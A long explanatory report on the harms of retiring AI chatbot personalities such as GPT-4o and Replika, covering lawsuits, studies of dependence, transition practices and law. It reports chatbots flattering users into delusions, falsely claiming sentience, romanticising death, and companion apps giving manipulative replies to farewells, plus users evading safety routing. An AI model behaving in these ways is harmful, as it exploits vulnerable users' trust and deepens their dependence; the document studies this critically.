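State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, but they also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

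These are all allegations, and a few dozen lawsuits can't show how often a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people does serious harm. But the lawsuits describe a plausible way for harm to happen. Someone suggests an unlikely idea and the chatbot agrees. The person comes back with a stronger version, and the chatbot, which has notes from the last conversation, agrees again.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* is about ChatGPT users who had delusions of this kind. One of them, Micky Small, went to a beach in April 2025 to meet a writer called Aven, who never came. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research on cases in which delusions and dependence built up over long conversations. In those cases, chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. The share is probably much lower in ordinary chats,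 because case research usually starts with people for whom something has gone wrong.

Even a rare problem could affect many ChatGPT users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same percentage had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may belong to more than one group. The figures cover every ChatGPT model, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition.

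OpenAI also had clinicians compare replies from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found that the newer model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies, depending on the subject. The company ran this comparison itself, but the result fits Keeman and Keeman's finding that GPT-4o was worse than a small GPT-5 model at recognising a crisis. Once a company has a safer replacement, it needs a good reason to keep the old model running.

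Replacing a model doesn't necessarily end the danger, though. One of the 33 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations during March and April, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. If he is right, more than one of ChatGPT's personalities had the problem.

### The case for letting adults keep it

On 10 February 2026, three days before GPT-4o's retirement, the #Keep4o campaign demanded that OpenAI restore legacy access, release the model's weights so that others could run it, and apologise. The campaign rejects the label "unhealthy attachment" and describes GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, especially for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD. It compares the model to a prosthetic. It also wants a "safety waiver", which would presumably let users accept the risks and avoid the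 safety router.

The strongest form of the argument for keeping the personality is about who should decide. Adults are allowed to drink, climb mountains and stay in relationships that their friends dislike. A woman who has used GPT-4o for a year knows what it does for her, while OpenAI mostly sees statistics about its users as a group. If the benefits go mainly to people who find other help hard to get, withdrawing the personality could hurt them even if it looks harmless on average.

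The campaign also accuses OpenAI of encouraging the attachment it later treated as a problem. The company launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with a demonstration of a warm, conversational assistant, and Sam Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The campaign says Altman told users in October 2025 that there were no plans to retire the model, and that people renewed subscriptions because of such assurances. If so, OpenAI owed those users more candour and care, but it's harder to see why it would owe them the same model indefinitely.

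Most of the campaign's numbers come from its own survey of 604 people. It reports that 75 percent of users gained human connections and only 1 percent had worse social lives. Among people who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47 percent said their therapists viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view. A survey that a campaign runs among its supporters will mostly miss people who had a bad experience and left. The campaign also compares the improvement in users' lives to the effect of antidepressants, but researchers measure that effect against a placebo group, and the survey had no comparison group.

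The campaign's use of other research is also unreliable. It says Lai's study established a "neurological" form of bereavement, but Lai analysed posts on X and took no brain measurements. It also treats Lai's figures on talk of rights as proof that the revolt was predictable, although the most striking figure comes from only 31 posts.

There is better evidence that chatbots help some people. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. They interviewed everyone first, and smaller groups then kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a final interview. Participants valued getting support immediately, without being judged or burdening friends. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost and said the chatbot had made life feel a lot less lonely.

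In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos did. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts.

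These benefits are real, but most come from having any chatbot to talk to, so they support keeping GPT-4o only if its replacements can't provide them. The campaign says GPT-5.2 met the needs of none of the accessibility users surveyed, but such an extreme result probably reflects who answered the survey more than how well the model works.

### What continued use does to people

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the largest early trial of longer use. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. The groups combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the user liked). The researchers then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

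People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is one of the weaker ones because the researchers did not control how much each person used ChatGPT. People who were already lonely may have used it more.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause and effect, but the differences were small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. People who used voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

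Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. It also did not test what happens when someone already attached to a model loses it. Its average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, whereas the Soulmate users in Banks's study averaged more than two hours.

Later in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published trials with more than 3,500 people that varied how strongly a model's behavior encouraged a relationship with the user. Participants showed signs of lasting attachment, but extended use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Together with De Freitas's experiments, this suggests that a companion can make someone feel better briefly without improving their wellbeing over time. Newer research cited by Vecchione and colleagues links long exposure to sycophantic AI with less satisfaction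 in human company.

Few trials last longer than a month, so evidence about longer periods comes mainly from observational studies. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, identified 3,451 Replika users by searching Reddit for phrases such as "my Replika". It compared each person's posts in the year before their first post on a Replika forum with their posts in the year after.

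The researchers matched these Replika users with similar Redditors who used assistants such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI, then compared how much each group changed. If posts about loneliness rose from 4 to 7 in 100 among Replika users and from 4 to 5 in a matched group, the researchers would assume that one of the three additional posts would have appeared anyway and attribute the other two to Replika.

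Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which can be healthy for someone who had been holding it in. But they also expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, users described feeling emotionally validated and more socially confident, but also relying too much on the app and withdrawing from other people.

This is the best evidence here that long use may do harm, but it has a serious weakness. Someone may join a Replika forum because their life is already getting worse, and matching can't fully correct for troubles that people haven't posted about. The researchers also drew the users from posts starting in January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play. The year after a user's first post probably includes that loss in some cases, so the study may partly measure harm from the disruption rather than from having a companion.

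### The case for keeping it for a time

Someone who accepts that GPT-4o was risky can still object to ending it overnight. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents many of the people suing OpenAI, came close to this view when she supported Character.AI's ban on teenagers' chats but worried about its suddenness. A company that has made people dependent has a duty to stop doing so, but it also has a duty to those who already are. Kelly and colleagues' comparison with therapy supports her concern, since clients cope better with an ending they have agreed to and prepared for.

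Companion users seem to want something between prohibition and deregulation. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users recruited on Reddit and found that they rejected both. The paper treats growing dependence as a risk of later harm, but distress after a company removes a companion as harm that has already happened. This distinction is a useful reminder not to count only the dangers of keeping a chatbot. But harm that has already happened isn't necessarily more important, because a risk that affects many people for years can do more damage than a fortnight of distress.

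OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o after August 2025 amounted to a version of this compromise. Subscribers kept the model for six more months while the router sent some sensitive messages to other models. Whether that was better than either alternative depends on what we can infer from users' grief, how much weight consent deserves and what people do with the extra time.

### What grief shows

Grief over a companion does not prove that it was good for the user or that the user was addicted, though campaigners often draw the first conclusion and critics the second. People grieve for partners who treated them badly as well as for kind parents.

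Two users could write the same heartbroken post on the day GPT-4o disappears. One might have used it to rehearse difficult conversations and made two friends that year, while the other might have stopped answering friends' messages because GPT-4o was easier company. A researcher couldn't tell from the posts which user was which, and would need to know how their lives had changed while they had the chatbot and how they got on some months after losing it.

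A chatbot's personality will often both help users and lead them to rely on it in worrying ways. The Chinese woman who had modelled a chatbot on her ex-boyfriend found it addictive and still wanted it back. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study also described both real help and worrying reliance. In their account, both arise because the chatbot is always available and never judges, which makes it comforting and hard to leave.

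The strength of users' grief is therefore a poor guide to whether a company should withdraw a personality, though a much better one to how carefully it should do so.

### Whether consent settles the matter

Consent would justify keeping GPT-4o available to an adult who understood the risks, could judge them clearly and had other choices. Many adults probably meet that standard. For example, a novelist who likes GPT-4o's dialogue and has friends, work and a doctor is knowingly taking a small risk.

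The standard is harder to meet for those who depend on the model most. Eom and colleagues found that knowing about the risks did not stop people using companions, so a warning and a tick-box would probably change little. The chatbot may also be damaging the person's judgement. A sycophantic model may well reassure someone who asks whether they rely on it too much, and someone whose delusion the model has encouraged can't weigh the danger of delusions.

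Users can also have few options for more ordinary reasons. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study couldn't afford $200 for a therapy session, or even the reduced rate an online service offered. Another wished she could talk to a person about her feelings but had nobody. The researchers call this "constrained choice". It weakens the claim that such users freely accepted the risks, but it also weakens the case for withdrawal, which would take away their only source of comfort without giving them a better one.

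Limiting GPT-4o to adults would not have been enough either, because only two of the first eight suits concern minors. The other six concern people aged 23 to 48, and the company would have needed to tell them apart from millions of adults who were fine. A user also cannot consent on behalf of other people. The federal case involves the death of a man's mother, who had not consented, whatever part ChatGPT played in her death.

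Users' consent supports giving adults a wide choice of tone and some time with an old model, but not switching off protections for people in crisis, because some of the users least able to judge a safety waiver would be the most drawn to it.

### Whether delay protects people

Keeping the old personality for longer gives users time to prepare, but also exposes them to it for longer. If a company could measure the risks, it could compare them directly. For an average user, a delay reduces serious harm only if:

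extra monthly risk from the old personality × months of delay < risk from an abrupt ending − risk from a prepared ending

Delaying the withdrawal of a personality gives users time to prepare, but it also prolongs their exposure to any extra risk the old personality carries compared with its replacement. Suppose an abrupt ending would seriously harm 5 users in 10,000, and good preparation would reduce that to 2. If the old personality seriously harms 1 more user in 10,000 each month than the new one would, a three-month delay cancels out the benefit of preparing. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They also leave out the ordinary pleasure and help people get from the old personality, which is a reason to allow more time when the risks are low.

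The flattering update of April 2025 had existed for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have become attached to it, and OpenAI was right to withdraw it at once. GPT-4o had been available for 21 months, which made ending it abruptly much more dangerous. But delaying a withdrawal does little good if users don't prepare for it. After August 2025, GPT-4o's subscribers got several more months with a model they loved, but without an end date they had little reason to start relying on it less.

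An average also hides the users who matter most to this decision. Each extra week may be dangerous for someone whose delusion is getting worse, while another year would probably do the novelist no harm. A company can partly address this by stopping the most dangerous replies immediately and retiring the rest of the personality later, as OpenAI tried to do with its router.

Safety routing also has drawbacks, and it can't protect people who have learned to avoid it. In the #Keep4o survey, 79 percent of accessibility users said the router had made GPT-4o harder or impossible to use, and the campaign reports that disabled users often avoided it during crises to escape the interventions. We can't tell from the survey how common this was, but some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed also felt stigmatised by safety features.

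## Which ways of making a change reduce the harm?

Warning users before altering or withdrawing a personality has the strongest evidence of reducing harm, though that evidence is a single experiment with 26 people. Researchers have good reasons to expect other practices to help but have hardly tested them.

An experiment is the best guide because the researchers decide who gets a warning. A comparison of real events is weaker because other differences between the companies can affect the result. A design proposal is weaker still because it applies what psychologists know about grief or therapy to chatbots and hasn't been tested on anyone.

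| Practice | Best evidence that it reduces distress |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | One small experiment |
| Legacy access | A comparison of events that can't separate it from other practical help |
| Export of chats and settings | The same comparison, plus users' accounts |
| Saying what changed and whether it is final | Patterns in public posts |
| User control of tone | Indirect, from tests of how models respond to instructions |
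| Referral to human support | Indirect, from therapy and from an experiment on taking a break from AI |
| A chance to say goodbye | Users' accounts and design proposals |
| Gradual rollout and testing with attached users | Design proposals |

### Advance notice

A warning gives people time to save what they want to keep, find other company and get used to the idea of a loss. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning also makes the loss hurt less. Each of their 26 participants interacted with an AI companion and experienced one of two endings, either sudden or with advance notice.

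People who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. The effect was large, with the warning accounting for about a quarter of the variation in reported loss that the other variables didn't explain (partial eta squared 0.252, p = 0.011). Among participants with a stronger one-sided bond with the companion, those who were warned scored 1.55 standard deviations lower than those who weren't, compared with 0.81 lower among the less attached.

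These estimates are imprecise. If each group had 13 people, only a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more would have been statistically significant, so the study was unlikely to detect a modest effect. If the researchers also divided people evenly by attachment, each of the last two figures is based on about 13 people. The plausible range would then be about 0.3 to 2.8 for the more attached and from just below zero to 1.9 for the less attached. The experiment supports giving a warning, but it doesn't establish that attached users benefit more from one. Participants also met their companion in the study, so the results are weak evidence about companions that people have talked to every night for two years.

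When Do and colleagues compared real events, they found no reliable immediate benefit from good communication. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues, who changed only the warning. Real companies that gave notice differed from those that didn't in many other ways, and some gave very little notice.

Nobody has tested how much notice people need. Kelly and colleagues propose a minimum period with repeated countdown reminders, each telling users what will change and what help will remain. They also classify changes by whether the company planned them and whether it told anyone. Safety patches and model updates often fall into the group they call "silent discontinuation", meaning the company scheduled the change but didn't tell users. The company could warn users of these changes with little effort, because it already knows the date.

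Advance notice can still cost a company money if people cancel their subscriptions early. Kim and colleagues found no commercial harm, but a study of 26 people can't show what millions of subscribers would do. Notice also keeps a harmful personality in use for longer.

Kelly and colleagues worry that telling people from the start that a chatbot is temporary might stop them from engaging enough to benefit. But they point out that fewer people drop out of time-limited therapy than of open-ended therapy, possibly because knowing when it will end encourages them to get on with the work.

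### What happened to Moxie's families

Moxie, a $799 robot that talked with young children, depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied. When Embodied ran out of money, it announced that the robot would stop working. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye to the robot. Some customers demanded refunds.

*Rip Moxie* (2026), a study led by Bengisu Cagiltay with Jonas, Tanaka and Su, analysed Embodied's public statements and users' online reactions. The researchers concluded that the company had missed opportunities to prepare families for the robot's final conversations. Without an organised ending, parents had to comfort their children, deal with the technical problems and explain what was happening. The researchers recommend that companies plan a robot's last interactions as carefully as its first ones. The statements and posts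 they studied show what some families went through, but not how the typical child coped.

Do and colleagues scored the same shutdown well on both notice and practical help. Embodied had announced it beforehand and released OpenMoxie, a project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers. Both judgements can be right, because a parent could have known the shutdown date and had some software but still not have known what to tell a six-year-old. If other companies' notices offered as little guidance, that may help explain why notice made so little difference in the comparison of events.

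### Saying what changed and whether it is final

A plain statement should tell users which part of the system changed, who decided it and whether the old version will return. It is meant to prevent two problems that appeared after Replika's change, when users felt rejected by their companions and kept trying to repair them. An invented example shows how short such a statement could be:

"On 1 March we will replace the model behind your companion. Your companion will keep its name and its notes from your chats, but it will sound different. This is our decision, and nothing you wrote caused it. We will not bring the old model back."

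The evidence that this would help comes mostly from Reddit posts, in which people who thought a loss was final seemed more likely to move on. That pattern can't show that a company statement would change anyone's beliefs. Timing probably matters too. Users of the companion app Chai discovered some limits by running into them, and the explanation came later, partly in Reddit comments, by which time many people will already have formed their own theory.

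A notice on a website also won't reach someone in the middle of a conversation. When a filter replaces a companion's reply, the product could label the new text as a message from the company. Replika's users had to work out from the stiff wording that the text came from the company. But a label also shows people exactly which messages trigger the filter, which makes it easier to avoid.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish explaining how a model produces its answers from explaining why the company is withdrawing it. Developers have put a lot of work into the first kind of explanation, but a grieving user mostly needs to know why the model is being withdrawn.

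It is easy to say that a change is final, but saying so helps only if the company means it. Luka at first insisted that Replika's filters would stay, then let existing users switch back to the old version in late March 2023. Many users were delighted, but they had less reason to believe Luka the next time it called something permanent. A company that is still undecided should say so and give a date for its decision.

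### Legacy access with a fixed end

Keeping an old model available beside the new one lets people compare the two and move gradually. It also restores their choice of model, which Lai considered important to the #Keep4o protest. With a fixed end date, users know how long they have to move.

Do and colleagues' data support practical help of this kind, though not legacy access specifically. When a company gave no help, loneliness rose more, and the language of grief became more negative by 0.66 standard deviations. The emotional intensity of that language also grew faster over the following days. Both grief results are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

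Any one kind of help was enough for a good score, so a company can't use the study to decide whether to spend its money on running an old model or on building a download button.

Legacy access is probably the most expensive practice on the list, because the company has to keep paying for computing and staff. It also leaves some users exposed to whatever was wrong with the old model. Kelly and colleagues go further than most and argue that some form of continued access may be better than even the best-planned ending. They write about mental health tools that work, so their argument is weaker for a model that may have encouraged delusions.

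### Does restoring a model teach people to protest?

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after thousands of people, according to The Decoder, protested with petitions and testimonials. Sam Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" in a Reddit post quoted by Fortune (2026), and thanked users for their passion. Readers could reasonably conclude from that post that the protest had worked.

The relief users got in August may therefore have made February worse, because it gave them a reason to keep campaigning and put off looking for other company. This is hard to prove, since the people who campaigned in February might have done so anyway, and they had also had six more months to become attached.

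Refusing to restore a model just to avoid setting a precedent would be a poor policy. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without notice, and leaving that mistake in place would have punished users for complaining about it. The company could have restored the model and announced its end date in the same post. Users would have had the model back and known that their protest had only delayed its removal.

Offering legacy access before anyone complains would be better still, since users would get the same help without having to fight for it. But the company has to keep to the end date it sets. If it extends that date after another outcry, users learn that the date is negotiable too.

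Withdrawing a model from only some products can also leave users hoping to keep it. Fortune reported that before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, some users were setting up their own versions through the API, which still offered the model. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep serving software developers for longer, but people hoping to save a companion could see that the model was still running.

### User control of tone

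If users can set a chatbot's warmth themselves, a new default doesn't have to change the chatbot's manner for everyone. The best evidence that this could work is the test in which a sentence of instructions made GPT-5 hold back its advice. That test measured only the model's replies, and nobody has shown that people who adjust the settings after an update grieve less.

Settings also can't restore everything. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* notes that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2's improved personality and customization, but that people believed the company had designed it to keep firmer boundaries. A user who misses GPT-4o's willingness to act as a partner won't get it back by raising the enthusiasm setting.

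Each new setting multiplies the combinations a company has to test, and the Elon University poll suggests that most people never adjust their settings. A company that relies on settings should tell people about them when it makes the change and carry over any choices they have already made.

Giving users control over the personality can backfire in two ways. A setting that goes too far could bring back the sycophancy the company was trying to remove, so warmth and agreement need to be handled separately. An attached user can also keep adjusting the controls in search of the old voice, the same cycle of repair that researchers found on Reddit. A button that switches to the old model for a fixed period at least gives a definite result.

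Kelly and colleagues suggest letting users control the pace of an ending, so that each person can cut down when ready. Their evidence is indirect. They cite a meta-analysis showing that personalised digital mental health programmes are more engaging and effective, but it did not test self-paced endings.

### Gradual rollout and testing with attached users

Companies often release an update to a small share of users first. This catches faults that affect many people, but it can easily miss harm to a few. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about 15 of them. If all 15 were heartbroken and everyone else slightly preferred the new model, the average would still show an improvement.

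A better test would recruit attached users separately, tell them what might change and let them return to the old version at any time. Researchers could have them compare the versions blind, then check on them for several weeks. It would be easy to find volunteers on companion forums, but many would be campaigners. Finding quieter users would mean searching intimate conversations for signs of attachment, which is a serious intrusion even for a good purpose.

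*"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends that companies assess how users are likely to understand a change before making it, and that they employ grief and mental health specialists on the product team. Do and colleagues designed their four risk dimensions for the same purpose, and a company can score a planned change on all four before release. These checks are inexpensive compared with training a model, but neither group has shown that they reduce distress.

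The MIT researchers also suggest phasing out features or running two models in parallel during a transition. Running both models lets people see a clear difference and move when they are ready. But altering one model a little every week might be worse than a single change, because users would notice something was wrong but couldn't say what had changed or when. A staggered release causes a similar problem for a few days, when one forum member says her companion has gone and another finds his unchanged.

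### Export of chats and settings

Kelly and colleagues suggest that saved conversations could act as a "transitional object", something familiar that makes a separation easier. They also suggest that the company supply a short summary with the person's goals, the coping skills they had practised and a crisis plan. A transcript can contain tens of thousands of messages, which makes it not much use to someone who needs help quickly.

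It is fairly cheap for companies to let users export their conversations. Inflection gave users of its assistant Pi an export tool when the company turned to business customers. The main danger is to privacy, since a file of someone's most intimate messages may end up on a shared laptop. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend that users start the download themselves and that companies keep as little data as possible afterwards.

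Most of the Soulmate users Banks surveyed coped by saving their companion's persona so they could recreate it elsewhere. An exported file can help users remember a companion, but they can also use it to rebuild the companion, which may then disappoint them repeatedly or run on a service with weaker safeguards.

One theory of grief holds that keeping a bond with the dead, for instance through their possessions, can be healthy. The MIT researchers decided against basing their designs on this theory because they feared that doing so would encourage dependence on the chatbot. Unlike a dead partner's letters, an archive of chats can be used to start another conversation.

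Withholding the export would not solve this. Users of the Chinese chatbots that closed in July 2026 copied messages by hand and had their companions write summaries of themselves. Refusing to help mainly hurts people with less time or technical skill, including those who only wanted a keepsake.

A company could offer the readable record and the summary of what the person had learned immediately, and provide the character's settings as a separate download. If the company is withdrawing a character because the character is dangerous, it has good reason to leave out the instructions that made the character dangerous. But users wrote many of those instructions themselves, and they should keep access to their own messages.

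### A chance to say goodbye

A final conversation could clearly mark the ending and let people say what they want to say. Kelly and colleagues propose a short closing script for services that have to stop too quickly for a gradual ending. It would acknowledge that attachment is normal, explain why the service is ending and help the user plan where to turn next. The MIT team suggests "sunset modes", in which the companion itself can talk about the coming change.

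Nobody has tested either idea on people losing a companion. Soulmate's users often faced the ending with their companions, which suggests that some people want to do this but doesn't show that it made them feel better.

Companies also have a motive to manipulate users who are saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) found that more than a third of replies to users' farewells in leading companion apps were manipulative. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that the research covered six popular platforms and that such replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. These users were only leaving a conversation. Begging someone to stay would be much crueller if the chatbot were about to disappear for good.

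Even a kind farewell could make things worse if the companion says that it is frightened or will miss the user, because this strengthens the impression that someone is dying. It is probably safest for the company to explain the ending in its own words and for the companion to help the user look back without claiming to suffer. People should also be able to skip the farewell, since someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may not want one.

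### The MIT team's four design principles

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings about Reddit posts into four principles and made mock-up screens for each. They drew the companion as a cloud because people know that clouds form and disperse.

| Principle | What the mock-up screens show |
|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | The app invites a user to end the relationship after she has reached out to a friend. The companion describes their connection as having a beginning, a middle and an end. |
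| Restoration, not rumination | The app reviews the social skills the user has practised and how she has used them with real people, then suggests a new "story". |
| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Role-play has a clear label and an exit button. It rehearses a particular difficulty, such as approaching someone at lunch, and ends with questions about what the user learned. |
| Relatedness, not dependency | The app suggests contacting a friend the user hasn't spoken to for a while and helps her write the message. |

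The researchers offer these designs for discussion and say they have not tested them with users. They also acknowledge that the theories of grief behind the designs come from Western psychology and that some people have no friend to write to.

One of the mock-ups, in which the companion itself proposes the ending, seems likely to cause trouble, because the team's own research describes users who experienced a change as their chatbot breaking up with them. A lonely person who finally phones a friend and is then invited to say goodbye to the chatbot could also feel punished for making progress. A trial would need to check for these reactions as well as for any benefit.

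The principles are mostly about designing a companion from the start, so they are less useful to a company that has to replace a model next month. Labelling role-play from the first day might prevent some attachment, but it can't undo an attachment that has lasted two years.

### Referral to human support

A company can help users find someone else to talk to, even if it can't provide each of them with a therapist. Kelly and colleagues recommend a directory of local options, including crisis lines, peer groups and low-cost clinics, with help choosing one and taking the first step. People with suicidal thoughts or a recent crisis would get earlier referrals, a longer taper where possible and, ideally, a human checking on them.

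They call the main obstacle the "scalability paradox". People often use these chatbots because no clinician is available, so a plan that needs clinicians will fail where it is most needed. They therefore want the basic protections to work automatically, with human help added wherever it is available.

One experiment suggests that time away from a chatbot can lead people to spend more time with each other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after they started using AI again. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people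 for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

This doesn't mean that taking a companion away would help its user. About 84 percent of the participants mainly used AI for productivity. All of them had agreed to the break and knew they could use ChatGPT again afterwards. Someone who loses their only confidant is in a very different position, and may have nobody to ask instead.

Referrals can also feel like rejection. The invented man whose sister hung up on him wanted a conversation, and he took the helpline number to mean that he wouldn't get one. A company could make this less likely by offering the referral alongside a reply, unless the danger is immediate, and by giving people the directory before the change instead of on the night they lose their companion.

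### What the law requires

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, asked 72 people in the US about Moxie's shutdown. They differed on who should be responsible for handling it, naming the company, parents, developers and government. So far, American lawmakers have said little about how companies should end companion products.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to set broad safety rules for companion chatbots. As enacted, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if people might be misled, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages that includes referring users to crisis services, and to remind known minors to take breaks. It does not require companies to give notice before changing or retiring a companion, or to help users with the transition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want California to extend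 its rules to endings.

New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal messages, along with regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. As enacted, it does not require notice or transition support either. Under both laws, someone who writes about suicide after losing a companion should get a referral, but only if they write to a chatbot that is still running.

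California's general privacy law may be more useful to people trying to save their chats, because it lets residents ask larger companies for a copy of their personal information. The law doesn't require companies to keep a personality available or to make the copy easy to read.

European consumer law goes further. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a company that makes a change with more than a minor negative effect on a customer's use of a continuing service must generally tell them reasonably far in advance. The customer can then end the contract without charge, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. This comes close to giving companies a legal incentive to keep the old version available. The directive leaves open whether a colder tone counts as more than a minor negative effect, and the right to cancel is little comfort to someone who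 wants the companion back. China's new rules also require companies to announce the end of a companion service, but set no minimum notice period.

### What other developers have promised

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published commitments on retiring models in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses. Its stated reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model, as well as safety, research and the possibility that models' welfare matters.

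A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available to users. Anthropic gives software developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but its November commitments include no equivalent notice period for people who use the Claude app. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic made an exception and kept the model available to paying subscribers.

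A company that keeps a retired model's weights could correct a mistaken retirement years later. But keeping them also makes it harder to tell an attached user truthfully that the model is gone forever. A careful notice would have to say that the company has kept the model but has no plan to bring it back, and some people will take in only that the model was kept.

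## How well do the lessons from companion apps fit ChatGPT?

Most of what we can learn from companion apps about why losing a chatbot's personality hurts also applies to ChatGPT. The lessons about whom to warn and about undoing an unpopular change fit less well. Luka knew that its customers had come for company, while OpenAI runs one product for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom want help with something else.

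### What is different about ChatGPT

Luka had advertised the intimacy it later took away, whereas OpenAI sells ChatGPT for many tasks. That weakens the argument that OpenAI owes anyone a companion, but losing one can be just as painful. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the 13 interviews and 43 survey responses behind *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*. None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a romantic partner; some had started with job applications and others with creative writing. Of the survey respondents, 93 percent had used ChatGPT for their companion, and only 23 percent had wanted a relationship at the outset.

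Early warnings are less useful for ChatGPT than for companion apps. A companion app can explain its limits on the first day, but when someone first asks ChatGPT for help with a CV, nobody knows that the conversation will become romantic.

OpenAI has also blurred the distinction between an assistant and a companion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o, and said it should act like a friend only if the user wanted that. A company that offers friendship as an option takes on some of a companion app's duties to the users who choose it.

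Attached users are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users but a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users were attached, which came to about 1.2 million people, nearly five times the number paying for Replika in March 2023. That strengthens the case for testing changes with attached users separately.

A small share of use can also produce a large share of the complaints. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT. Emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5 percent of complaints about GPT-5, while OpenAI estimated that such engagement made up 1.9 percent of use. This contrast supports the researchers' argument that how common a type of use is doesn't reliably predict how much a change will matter. It doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because one figure covers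 forum complaints and the other covers ChatGPT messages.

ChatGPT also has to serve people who want help with work and people who want comfort, using the same model. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI emphasised software engineering and fewer false statements, and it could hardly give up those improvements for everyone just because some users missed GPT-4o's sense of humour. Even some people with companions preferred GPT-5. One user told Lee and colleagues that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". So restoring the old version for everyone is a worse remedy for ChatGPT than it was for Replika, and letting people choose is a better one.

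Lai points out that researchers know much less about losing one model inside a service that keeps running. Someone who has lost GPT-4o may have to ask its replacement for help with a tax return the next morning, which could make it harder to get away from the loss.

Lee and colleagues argue that the risks of identity discontinuity are greater on general-purpose platforms, because companionship there competes with other product goals and with safety policies. This is a good reason to expect more disruptions, but it doesn't show that each one hurts users more. Lee and colleagues didn't compare ChatGPT with a companion app, and in De Freitas's study the share of negative posts rose more for Replika than for ChatGPT.

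ChatGPT also changes often. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists about 30 releases and updates in the year to October 2025, from shopping search to GPT-5. GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, which Wu calculates is the longest run of any default since the original ChatGPT model. People will have less time to become attached to most later models. The relationships in Lee and colleagues' survey had lasted about ten months on average, and at the pace of 2026, a subscriber's default model would change several times in that period.

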